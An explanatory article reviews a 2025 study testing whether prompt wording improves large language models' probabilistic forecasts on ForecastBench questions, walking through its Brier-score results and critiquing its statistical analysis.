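# Can better prompts make AI models better forecasters? The 2025 study by Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers

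## What did the study ask, and how did it test the prompts?

Judgemental forecasting means putting probabilities on outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as a change of government or next month's interest rate. Good forecasts usually come from combining the estimates of many experienced forecasters, which is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a faster source of estimates. A prompt is the text a model receives, in this case the instructions that accompany a forecasting question. Prompt engineering is the work of wording those instructions to improve the answers.

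In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompt engineering improves AI models' forecasts. They compared 37 prompts, and later 18 longer ones, with a one-sentence request for a probability, and concluded that a prompt's wording matters very little.

Other researchers had improved forecasts by fine-tuning models (training them further on examples of the task), building systems that fetch relevant news, or pooling the answers of several models, but these methods take money and engineering time. The study looked at prompts because a new one takes minutes to write and fits into almost any existing system. Most earlier projects had used only one prompt or a handful, because testing more multiplies the cost of an experiment, so an easy gain might have gone unnoticed.

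Philipp Schoenegger worked at the London School of Economics and Cameron Jones at the University of California, San Diego. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, are psychologists best known for studying human forecasters. They led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The term superforecaster comes from that work and means a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

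### Why wording might have mattered

The best-known success of prompt engineering is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set, GSM8K. The same words did not improve accuracy on common-sense questions. This matters for forecasting because a question about next year's politics can't be answered by working through a series of sums.

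The arithmetic gains also came from an older generation of models. In the same month as the forecasting study, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) published *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, which reported tests on graduate-level science questions. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step improved its average score by 11.7%, compared with about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini. Those two are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, so they already do this without the instruction.

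Research on people gave a different reason to hope that prompts could help. In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, volunteers who took a training module of an hour or less scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained volunteers, depending on the year. Of the techniques taught, the use of base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past, was most clearly associated with accuracy. For example, a forecaster asked whether a coup will succeed would start with the share of past coups that succeeded, then consider the details of the case. It was not yet known whether one sentence in a prompt could improve a model's forecasts as much as this training improved people's.

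### How the study scored a forecast

The measure of accuracy throughout is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast on question i, oᵢ the outcome and N the number of questions. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance. If the event happens, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

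Because the score squares the errors, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as answering 50%, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

Schoenegger had used this measure before. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their prompt cast the model as a superforecaster and told it to consider comparison classes and base rates. Over 23 yes/no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20, worse than the 0.07 for the median of the human crowd. Schoenegger and Park could not statistically distinguish GPT-4's score from the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Because they used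 only one prompt, they could not tell whether the superforecaster instructions had helped GPT-4, harmed it or made no difference. Finding out would require a comparison with a plainer prompt.

### Study 1: 37 short prompts

The 2025 study makes such a comparison. Its control prompt is only a request for an estimate between 0% and 100%, written as "Forecast: X%", followed by the question. Each of the 37 treatment prompts adds one idea to that request or rephrases it slightly. For instance, the chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to approach the question step by step and explain the reasoning at each stage. The control prompt doesn't forbid a model to reason before it answers, and Meincke and colleagues found that many models do so without being told to.

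Schoenegger and colleagues took ideas for their prompts from research on language models, human forecasting and the wider psychology of judgement. They sorted the prompts into four types before collecting any data.

| Type | Prompts | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Reflection | 5 | Encouragement to think, with no method attached | Re-Reading: the question appears twice |
| Framework | 17 | A format or method for reaching the forecast | Premortem: imagine that the event has happened, then that it has not, and explain each outcome |
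| Information | 11 | Extra information, or a request for it | Base Rate First: find how often similar events have occurred, then adjust for this case |
| Incentives | 4 | A motive or stakes | Emotional Prompt: the forecast is very important to the user's career |

The types overlap. Bayesian Reasoning counts as an Information prompt, though it prescribes a procedure as strictly as any Framework prompt. The model must start from a prior probability, an estimate based on history or general knowledge, then revise it after each new piece of information and give the final revision as its forecast. Frequency-Based Reasoning, also an Information prompt, is one short question: out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?

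In Step-Back, one of the Framework prompts, the model names a general principle that could guide its reasoning. In Propose-Evaluate-Select, another Framework prompt, it writes five candidate answers, weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each and picks the most promising. One of the Incentives prompts offers a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, and the tip falls by $2 per percentage point to nothing at 50%. Read literally, this prompt rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they turn out right.

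The researchers gave all 38 prompts to four models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. None of these is a reasoning model. Each model answered every question once under every prompt, for a planned 3,800 forecasts per model and 15,200 in all. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 so that answers would vary as little as possible. They capped each reply at 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and did not repeat a query when a model declined to answer. The models had no search engine or news articles.

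The 100 questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes how it works. Every night, an automated system gathers yes/no questions about the future. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold Markets. The system generates others by filling in templates with data from sources such as Yahoo Finance or FRED, a database of economic statistics.

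The study's sample shows the difference between the two kinds. One question, from Manifold Markets, is "Will Ukraine regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024?" By that December, an informed person could answer with near certainty. Another is how likely it is that the daily average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport, in central France, will be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. Without a weather report, a forecaster has little to go on beyond the season. A third, from Wikipedia, is whether a vaccine for Fusobacterium infection will exist by 15 December. A forecaster needs little more for this one than a sense of how rarely new vaccines appear in any given week.

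The study used one-week questions like these because of its timetable. ForecastBench's data-based questions have horizons from seven days to ten years, but the researchers sampled from the question set dated 8 December 2024 and wanted answers by the end of that month, so only the seven-day versions fit. ForecastBench also supplies each question with a current value, such as the latest market price or a chess player's present rating, and with background text where the source provides it. The study's prompts contained only the question.

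The December date ensured that the models had to forecast the outcomes instead of recalling them from their training data, which ended in July 2024 for both Claude models, December 2023 for Llama and October 2023 for GPT-4o. A model with more recent data may have more background information on a question, but this does not distort the comparison, because the authors compared prompts within each model and did not rank the models against one another.

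### Study 2: longer prompts and reasoning models

People who build forecasting systems usually write long prompts with several steps rather than prompts with a single idea, and a combination of steps might help even if each does little alone. Study 2 therefore tested 18 longer prompts against the same control, on the same 100 questions.

Ten of these were compound prompts, which combine instructions from Study 1. The authors started from nine short prompts that had looked promising in their secondary analysis. Seven of the compound prompts pair two instructions, such as Base Rate First and Chain of Thought. An eighth collects the promising ideas from research on human judgement, a ninth collects those from research on language models, and the tenth and longest contains nearly everything.

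Three more prompts came from automatic tools: OpenAI's prompt generator, Anthropic's prompt generator and an Anthropic tool that rewrites an existing prompt. If one of these had worked well, a user could have got better forecasts without any skill in writing prompts.

The remaining five came from earlier papers on forecasting with language models. One is the "scratchpad" of Danny Halawi and colleagues, in which the model lists reasons for no, then reasons for yes, and weighs them. The most elaborate is a prompt that experienced human forecasters wrote for Karger and colleagues. The model turns the question into a statement about the future and gives odds that it is true. It then thinks of two or three related statements, works out how the odds would change if each were true, and gives a final figure. Schoenegger and colleagues adjusted the borrowed prompts slightly, moving the question to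 the end and making the answer format uniform.

They also added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, to the original four. These produce a long hidden chain of reasoning before the visible answer, so they have something like chain-of-thought prompting built in. The authors wanted to know whether prompts that affect ordinary models also affect these. They ran o1 and o1-mini at a temperature of 1 and doubled the output limit to 4,000 tokens.

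### How the authors compared each prompt with the control

Some questions are much harder than others, so a raw average of Brier scores reflects question difficulty as well as the effect of the prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore computed a difference score for each question and model by subtracting the Brier score under the control prompt from the score under the treatment prompt. A negative difference means the treatment prompt did better. Suppose the control produces a forecast of 60% and Base Rate First produces 70%. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.09, and the difference is −0.07. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.36 and 0.49, and the difference is +0.13.

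In Study 1, each prompt has up to 400 difference scores, from 100 questions and four models. The authors preregistered two ways of analysing them, meaning they filed the plan publicly in advance and could not pick a flattering method afterwards.

The primary analysis is a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some questions and some models having consistently higher or lower scores. It treats each difference score as a sum:

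difference = average effect of the prompt + shift for the question + shift for the model + noise

The regression includes a shift for the question because all 37 prompts share a single control forecast on a given question and model. If that forecast is badly off, all 37 prompts look good on the question, and the regression can attribute the apparent improvement they share to the question. The study then tested whether each prompt's average effect differed from zero.

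The secondary analysis is a t-test for each prompt. It checks whether the average of the prompt's difference scores is further from zero than chance would readily explain, given how much the scores vary. It is easier to follow than the primary analysis, but it treats all 400 scores as independent, even though they are grouped by question and model.

Both analyses give each prompt a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. That threshold is too loose for 37 tests, because even if no prompt had any effect, we would expect about two significant results (37 × 0.05 = 1.85). If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be about 85%.

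Schoenegger and his colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 37 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.05/37, or about 0.0014, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, and so on. The procedure finds the highest-ranked p-value that meets its threshold and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. A prompt with a p-value of 0.03 would be significant if it were the only one tested, but with 37 tests it is significant only if many other prompts also have low p-values.

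## Which prompts helped, which hurt, and by how much?

In Study 1, most of the 37 short prompts barely changed accuracy. The best prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.019 and the worst raised it by 0.028. Averaged over all prompts, the four models' scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

The table lists the prompts with the largest effects and some popular ones that had almost no effect. A negative difference means the prompt produced better forecasts than the control did. The last column shows which differences stayed significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

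| Prompt | What it asks for or adds | Average difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | In how many of 100 similar cases would the event happen? | −0.019 | In the t-test only |
| Base Rate First | Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.016 | In the t-test only |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step and explain each stage | −0.016 | No |
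| Step-Back | State a general principle that could guide the reasoning | −0.015 | In the t-test only |
| Superforecasting Persona (short) | "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.006 | No |
| High Personal Stakes | The user begs the model not to let them down | 0.000 | No |
| Emotional Prompt | The forecast matters to the user's career | 0.000 | No |
| Tipping | A tip of up to $100, largest for forecasts of 0% or 100% | +0.002 | No |
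| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior and update it after each piece of information | +0.025 | In both analyses |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five candidate answers, weigh them and pick the most promising | +0.028 | In both analyses |

The evidence that some prompts do harm is stronger than the evidence that any prompt helps. Chain of Thought had the same average gain as Base Rate First, but its gain was not statistically significant in the t-test because its effect varied more from one forecast to the next.

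A gain of 0.019 is about 9% of a typical score in this study. A short training module gave human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project a gain of similar size. Bastani, Kucinskas and Karger (2025) reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench's leaderboard and GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time, scored 0.101, a difference of 0.020. Those scores are adjusted for question difficulty and come from different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a prompt that reliably improved scores by 0.019 would be worth using.

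Schoenegger and colleagues thought the two base-rate prompts looked especially promising, since they match what works for people. Their account of Step-Back is less convincing, because they describe it as having the model reassess its first forecast, but the prompt only asks for a high-level principle. If Step-Back does help, it may work much like a base rate. For example, the principle "new vaccines take years" suggests a low probability of a vaccine by next week.

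Some prompts with no forecasting advice also seemed to help. Echo, which has the model repeat the question before answering, lowered the score by 0.011, and Deep Breath, which tells the model to take a deep breath, lowered it by 0.009. Of the 37 prompts, 25 beat the control, and it seems unlikely that 25 different ideas all improve forecasts. Every prompt was compared with the same control forecasts, so if those were slightly worse than usual by chance, almost any prompt would look good. The average difference across the 37 prompts was about −0.005, so Frequency-Based Reasoning did only about 0.014 better than the average prompt.

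The short superforecaster persona had no clear effect. Schoenegger and Park had also given GPT-4 a superforecaster prompt in a 2023 tournament, and could not tell whether it had mattered. In Study 2, a longer persona prompt that explained the Brier score and gave advice on base rates and on balancing opposite errors gained 0.010, which was not significant even before correction. Study 1 tested the Brier score explanation separately, in a prompt called Scoring Rule, and the difference was +0.002.

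The tip did affect individual forecasts, but the improvements and losses cancelled out. Scores varied about as much under Tipping as under Chain of Thought. Another prompt, Abstention, let the models decline to forecast. They often did, so the comparison with the control covers 238 forecasts, against about 390 for most prompts. On the questions they answered, their accuracy was almost the same as under the control (−0.002).

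### Did longer prompts do better?

The longer prompts in Study 2 did no better than the best short ones. The most accurate of these longer prompts was All Human, which lowered the score by 0.017. It combines the promising ideas from research on human judgement: base rates, pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and the "out of 100 similar cases" question. The longest compound prompt, All, adds the ideas from research on language models and lowered the score by 0.014. In the t-tests, six of the 18 prompts beat the control before correction, but none did afterwards.

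If each instruction supplied something the other lacked, a pair should beat both of its parts. None of the seven pairs did.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning + Chain of Thought | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Chain of Thought + Deep Breath | −0.016 | −0.009 | −0.015 |
| Base Rate First + Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.012 |
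| Step-Back + Hypothetical Scenario Analysis | −0.015 | −0.012 | −0.009 |
| Echo + Chain of Thought | −0.011 | −0.016 | −0.008 |
| Base Rate First + Chain of Thought | −0.016 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Hypothetical Scenario Analysis + Premortem | −0.012 | −0.013 | −0.004 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because Study 2 added the reasoning models. Schoenegger and colleagues also built the pairs from the nine prompts that had looked best in Study 1, and some of those had probably done well by chance. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that the gains add up. Base Rate First and Chain of Thought gained 0.016 each on their own, but 0.007 when combined.

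Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt generators did about as well as the better pairs, at −0.011 and −0.012. Anthropic's tool for improving an existing prompt made almost no difference (−0.001), though it produced long instructions that had the model rate each factor from 1 to 10. The scratchpad prompt from Halawi and colleagues gained only 0.004.

The odds-ratio prompt, which experienced human forecasters wrote for Karger and colleagues, was the only long prompt that clearly stood out, and it made forecasts worse. It raised the Brier score by 0.016 on average. That difference was not significant in the t-test after correction, but the primary analysis found a significant increase of 0.023.

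For each of the 18 prompts, the primary estimate is 0.007 to 0.009 higher than the simple average, and the 18 primary estimates add up to almost exactly zero. We would expect this if the primary analysis compared each prompt with the average of all 18 prompts rather than with the control. If so, the odds-ratio prompt was clearly worse than the other long prompts, but less clearly worse than the one-sentence request.

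Schoenegger and colleagues report that the results were largely the same for the reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. These models also didn't forecast better overall. They scored 0.216 and 0.217, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.208 and 0.207. Extra reasoning may have helped little because the questions covered only one week and the models had no news to read.

### Why did the Bayesian prompt make forecasts worse?

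Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a probability, so it is surprising that asking models to use it made their forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning. They also suggest that the Propose-Evaluate-Select prompt led to inconsistent reasoning because models struggle to propose and judge competing answers in a single reply.

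Later work gives the first guess some support. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world of protein types, with all the probabilities needed to work out the correct answer by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models drifted far from that answer after a few experiments, but recent models came very close to it with reasoning switched on. However, the models without reasoning had to state their probabilities with no working, whereas the Bayesian prompt in Study 1 invited models to write out each step. A forecaster also has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence counts, while Filbry and colleagues gave the models that information. Study 2 did not include the Bayesian prompt, so it can't show whether o1 would have handled it better.

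The published averages allow a different check. We can split any Brier score into three parts, writing p for the forecast and o for the outcome:

mean Brier score = 0.25 + mean (p − 0.5)² − 2 × mean (p − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

The 0.25 is the score for always saying 50%. The next term measures boldness, or how far the forecasts are from 50%, and always makes the score worse. The last term measures agreement with the outcomes. It improves the score when forecasts fall on the correct side of 50%, and its effect is larger the further they are from 50%. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) discusses a closely related formula that J. F. Yates published in 1982. Yates concluded that forecasters should vary their forecasts as little as they can without losing any ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

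If a forecaster says either 40% or 60% on every question and is on the correct side 60% of the time, the boldness term is 0.01, the agreement term is 0.02, and the score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead says 20% or 80% and is still on the correct side 60% of the time, boldness rises to 0.09 but agreement only to 0.06, so the score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Bolder forecasts improve the score only if they come with enough extra information. For example, if the bolder forecaster is on the correct side 70% of the time, agreement reaches 0.12 and the score falls to 0.22.

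We can calculate boldness from the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the forecasts under each prompt, because mean (p − 0.5)² = SD² + (mean − 0.5)². We can then calculate the change in agreement from the change in boldness and the published change in Brier score.

| Prompt | Boldness | Change in boldness | Change in agreement | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.036 | | | |
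| Chain of Thought | 0.053 | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | 0.063 | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | 0.051 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

This calculation is approximate because it uses rounded averages and the models did not answer exactly the same questions under every prompt. A change of 0.002 is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The differences between the prompts are much larger.

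A typical forecast was about 19 percentage points from 50% under the control prompt and about 25 points from 50% under the Bayesian prompt. The extra distance carried almost no information about what would happen, and it accounts for all the accuracy lost under the Bayesian prompt. Chain of Thought also moved forecasts further from 50%, but it improved their agreement with the outcomes enough to outweigh the harm from the extra distance, so accuracy rose overall.

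This fits the authors' guess and suggests how the imitation might go wrong. The models could not search for news, so they had no new evidence to update on and could only list things they already knew, revising the probability after each one. Suppose a model starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and lists three considerations that each double the odds. It ends at 8 to 4, or 67%. If the three are the same fact in different words, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%.

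Double counting of this kind is a known problem for systems that apply Bayes' rule to text. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that the most accurate version of such a system gave each piece of evidence only about a third of its calculated weight, and still did worse than letting the model revise its own probability. Nobody has published a check of the models' written answers in Study 1 for double counting, so this remains only a plausible explanation.

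About half of Propose-Evaluate-Select's loss seems to have come from boldness, and the other half from forecasts that agreed less with the outcomes than the control's did. The weaker agreement fits the suggestion that the models' reasoning became inconsistent. Picking one answer out of five also discards any information in the other four, which averaging would have kept. Self-Consistency, which has the model write three answers and choose the most consistent one, was also slightly worse than the control (+0.005), though not significantly.

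### Did base-rate prompts help just by lowering the forecasts?

The base-rate prompts also lowered the average forecast from about 45% under the control to about 43%. If most questions resolved No, lower forecasts would score better even if the model were no better at telling which questions would resolve Yes. Part of the gain might therefore come from a general shift towards No.

Schoenegger and colleagues do not report what share of their questions resolved Yes, but other question sets suggest it was below half. Murphy found that 29% and 26% of questions resolved Yes in two ForecastBench samples from late 2025. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports about 30% for yes/no questions on Metaculus.

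In Yates's formula, the Brier score includes the square of the gap between the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved Yes. If that share was 28%, moving the average forecast from 45% to 43% would lower the score by 0.17² − 0.15², or about 0.006, which is roughly a third of the improvement from the two base-rate prompts. If the share was 35%, the same shift would lower the score by about 0.004. So lower forecasts probably explain some of the improvement, but not most of it.

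In Study 2, the same effect could explain much more. Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning together lowered the average forecast to 38.4%. Assuming the control again averaged about 45%, that shift alone would produce a gain of 0.018 if 28% of outcomes were Yes, or 0.009 if 35% were. The pair's actual gain was 0.012.

The odds-ratio prompt moved forecasts the other way, to an average of 50%. Under the same assumptions, that shift alone would worsen the score by 0.013 to 0.020, and it actually worsened by 0.016. The prompt's elaborate steps may have hurt only by making the models overestimate the chance of Yes.

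The models' scores would also look poor if few questions resolved Yes. If 28% did, a forecaster who answered 28% to every question would score 0.20, better than the average score of any of the four models in Study 1.

All of this depends on the mix of questions. In Murphy's two samples, 14% and 11% of the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites resolved Yes, compared with 44% and 41% of those generated from data. Among questions about temperatures at French weather stations, a type the 2025 study also used, 95% and 80% resolved Yes. If most of the questions were like these, a prompt that lowered every forecast would make the scores worse.

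## How firmly do the numbers support the conclusion that prompts matter little?

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering has "a minimal to nonexistent effect" on forecasting accuracy. Their results rule out large gains but not small ones, which a test can miss if it has too little data. A reliable improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 in the Brier score would still be useful, so the precision of the estimates matters.

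### How small a gain could the study detect?

The standard error of an average is roughly how far chance would move it from the true value. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the 370 difference scores have a standard deviation of 0.114, so the standard error is 0.114/√370, or about 0.006. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.031 to −0.007. The true gain could be anywhere from about a third to over one and a half times the measured 0.019.

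The gain from Chain of Thought was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but that doesn't mean the prompt had no effect. Its interval runs from −0.029 to −0.003, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no gain to a gain larger than any the study measured.

The correction makes small gains harder to detect. In Study 1's t-tests, a p-value had to be below about 0.007 to count as significant, so an average change had to be at least 0.016 from zero. A prompt with a true gain of 0.01 would reach that threshold only about 15% of the time, and one with a true gain of 0.02 about 75% of the time.

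Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions a comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With a standard deviation of 0.114 and a gain of 0.01, n is about 1,000. If the result also has to pass the strictest correction for 37 tests, n rises to about 2,100. The study had 100 questions, each answered by four models.

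To show that a prompt makes no practical difference, researchers must decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to test for changes in models' behaviour. If we set the limit at 0.01 in either direction and use the 90% intervals usual for such tests, the two emotional appeals (High Personal Stakes and Emotional Prompt) pass comfortably and Scoring Rule only just passes. The other 34 short prompts fail, so the study can't exclude an effect of 0.01 for them.

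Comparing forecasts on the same questions made the estimates much more precise. Individual Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If each prompt had received its own set of questions, the difference between two scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.24. Using the same questions cut this to about 0.11, which improved precision as much as collecting four times as many forecasts would have.

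### Are there really 390 independent scores per prompt?

The roughly 390 scores for each prompt come from only 100 questions, and the models' scores on a question tend to rise and fall together. If a prompt raises all four forecasts and the event doesn't happen, all four scores get worse, but the t-test counts them as four separate pieces of evidence. Miller warns against pooling several answers to one question this way. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

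The table shows how much this could matter. The third column assumes, like the t-tests, that every score is independent. The last column assumes that the four models' scores on each question are perfectly correlated, which leaves only 100 independent scores per prompt.

| Prompt | Average difference | 95% interval, all scores independent | 95% interval, 100 independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.019 | −0.031 to −0.007 | −0.041 to +0.003 |
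| Base Rate First | −0.016 | −0.027 to −0.005 | −0.037 to +0.005 |
| Chain of Thought | −0.016 | −0.029 to −0.003 | −0.041 to +0.009 |
| Emotional Prompt | 0.000 | −0.009 to +0.009 | −0.018 to +0.018 |
| Tipping | +0.002 | −0.012 to +0.016 | −0.025 to +0.029 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.025 | +0.008 to +0.042 | −0.009 to +0.059 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.028 | +0.013 to +0.043 | −0.002 to +0.058 |

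The correct values probably lie between those in the two columns, but the published averages don't show how strongly the models' scores were correlated. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the p-value for Frequency-Based Reasoning from 0.001 to about 0.02, too high to remain significant after the correction.

The questions also overlap. ForecastBench generates many of them from templates, and a warm week in France changes the answers for several weather stations. If the sample contained many such groups, even the intervals in the last column would be too narrow. This is a common problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

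### Did the control have bad luck?

All 37 short prompts were compared with the same control forecasts, so if those forecasts were unusually poor by chance, every prompt would look better than it is. Before correction, nine prompts beat the control in the t-tests, when chance alone would produce about one. Because the control was shared, those nine results are weaker evidence that prompts help than they would be if the tests were independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same questions and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false positive in 19% of simulations, against 26% for independent tests. The average number of false positives is the same in both cases, so when tests share data, a set of tests is less likely to contain any false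 positives but tends to contain more when it does.

Running the models at temperature 0 does not remove this kind of luck. Suppose a model assigns almost equal probability to the answers 40% and 60%. At temperature 0 it always gives the slightly more likely answer, and a trivial change in wording can switch it to the other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so can leave noise that averaging repeated answers would otherwise reduce.

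The study's Structure prompt makes the same request as the control but lays it out under headings, without adding forecasting advice. Its difference scores had a standard deviation of 0.101, almost as large as the 0.106 for Base Rate First. Much of the movement in individual forecasts therefore seems to come from changing the prompt's text at all, regardless of the content of the change.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same test, variation in a model's answers to a given question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging cut the smallest difference that a paired test could detect from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Schoenegger and colleagues could have done something similar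 by writing several versions of the control and of each idea and averaging their scores.

The published results allow a rough check on how much luck affected the control's score. Thirteen of the short prompts, including Structure, Tipping and Emotional Prompt, add no task beyond the forecast, so they are nearly repeats of the control. They beat it by only 0.002 on average. The other 24 prompts have the model write or work something out first. Excluding the two harmful ones, this group beat the control by an average of 0.009.

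This suggests that the control was not especially unlucky, and that writing almost anything before the forecast may help a little. A prompt in Study 2 that told the model to output only its forecast fits this pattern, as it gained just 0.002. But a pattern found after seeing the results can easily be a coincidence, so this one would need testing on new questions.

### What did the primary analysis compare?

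The primary estimates for Study 2 look like differences from the average prompt, not from the control as the paper states. Study 1's primary estimates follow the same pattern. They also add up to about zero, and they exceed the simple averages by a nearly constant 0.005, the amount by which the average prompt beat the control.

The standard errors also support this. For All Human, the most accurate prompt in Study 2, the primary analysis implies a standard error of about 0.0055, compared with 0.0065 in the t-test. The shift for each question affects all the prompts, so it cancels out when prompts are compared with each other but would remain in a comparison with the control. Comparisons between prompts can therefore be more precise.

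The column headed "p-value" also seems to be wrong, because its values appear to have already been adjusted with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. All Human has a z-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −1.649, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, but the table gives 0.77. Five other prompts with different z-ratios also have 0.77. The correction often gives neighbouring results the same value, and applying it to the p-values implied by the table's z-ratios produces 0.77. In Study 1, a z-ratio of −2.563 gives a p-value of 0.0104, the third smallest of the 37. Correcting it once gives 0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128, which is printed as the uncorrected p-value. The next column, headed as the adjusted p-value, seems to apply the correction a second time.

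The default settings of emmeans, a package for the statistical software R, could explain both features. According to its manual, Lenth and Piaskowski (2026), *Estimated Marginal Means, aka Least-Squares Means*, the contrast() function by default compares each group with the average of all groups, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which R also labels "fdr". A help page for the April 2021 version, Quantargo's *Contrasts and linear functions of EMMs*, lists the same default comparison, so it was probably also the default when the researchers analysed their data. If they ran contrast() with these settings and then corrected the p-values again themselves, they would get tables like the published ones. This is an inference from the numbers, and the analysis code would settle it.

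The choice of comparison matters more than the double correction, which leaves the same prompts significant. In Study 1, measuring from the average prompt makes every gain look 0.005 smaller and every loss 0.005 larger, so the loss from Bayesian Reasoning grows from 0.025 to 0.030.

This partly explains why the paper presents the harm as better established than the gains. In the t-tests, which do compare prompts with the control, the loss from Propose-Evaluate-Select is 3.7 standard errors from zero, the gain from Frequency-Based Reasoning is 3.3, and the loss from Bayesian Reasoning is 2.9. So the evidence that the Bayesian prompt does harm is slightly weaker than the evidence that Frequency-Based Reasoning helps.

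Measuring from the average prompt cancels out any bad luck in the control, but it doesn't show whether adding instructions is better than simply asking for a probability. If the inference about the tables is right, the study's only evidence on that question is the t-tests. After correction, they show small gains from three prompts and losses from two in Study 1, and no significant effects in Study 2. All these results depend on treating the models' scores as independent.

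### How widely do the results apply?

The study's strengths include its preregistered plan and its use of questions that resolved after the models' training. Schoenegger and his colleagues also published tables with the wording and results of every prompt, including those that had no effect. Readers outside the team needed those tables to notice the problems with the primary analysis.

The study tested most ideas in only one wording, and some wordings were a poor fit for the task. The Premortem prompt has the model imagine that "It's one year from now", although the questions resolved within weeks. Few-Shot, which gives the model sample forecasts to imitate, uses examples of 65%, 40% and 55%, all fairly close to 50%. A poor result for one of these prompts is weak evidence of how a better version would do.

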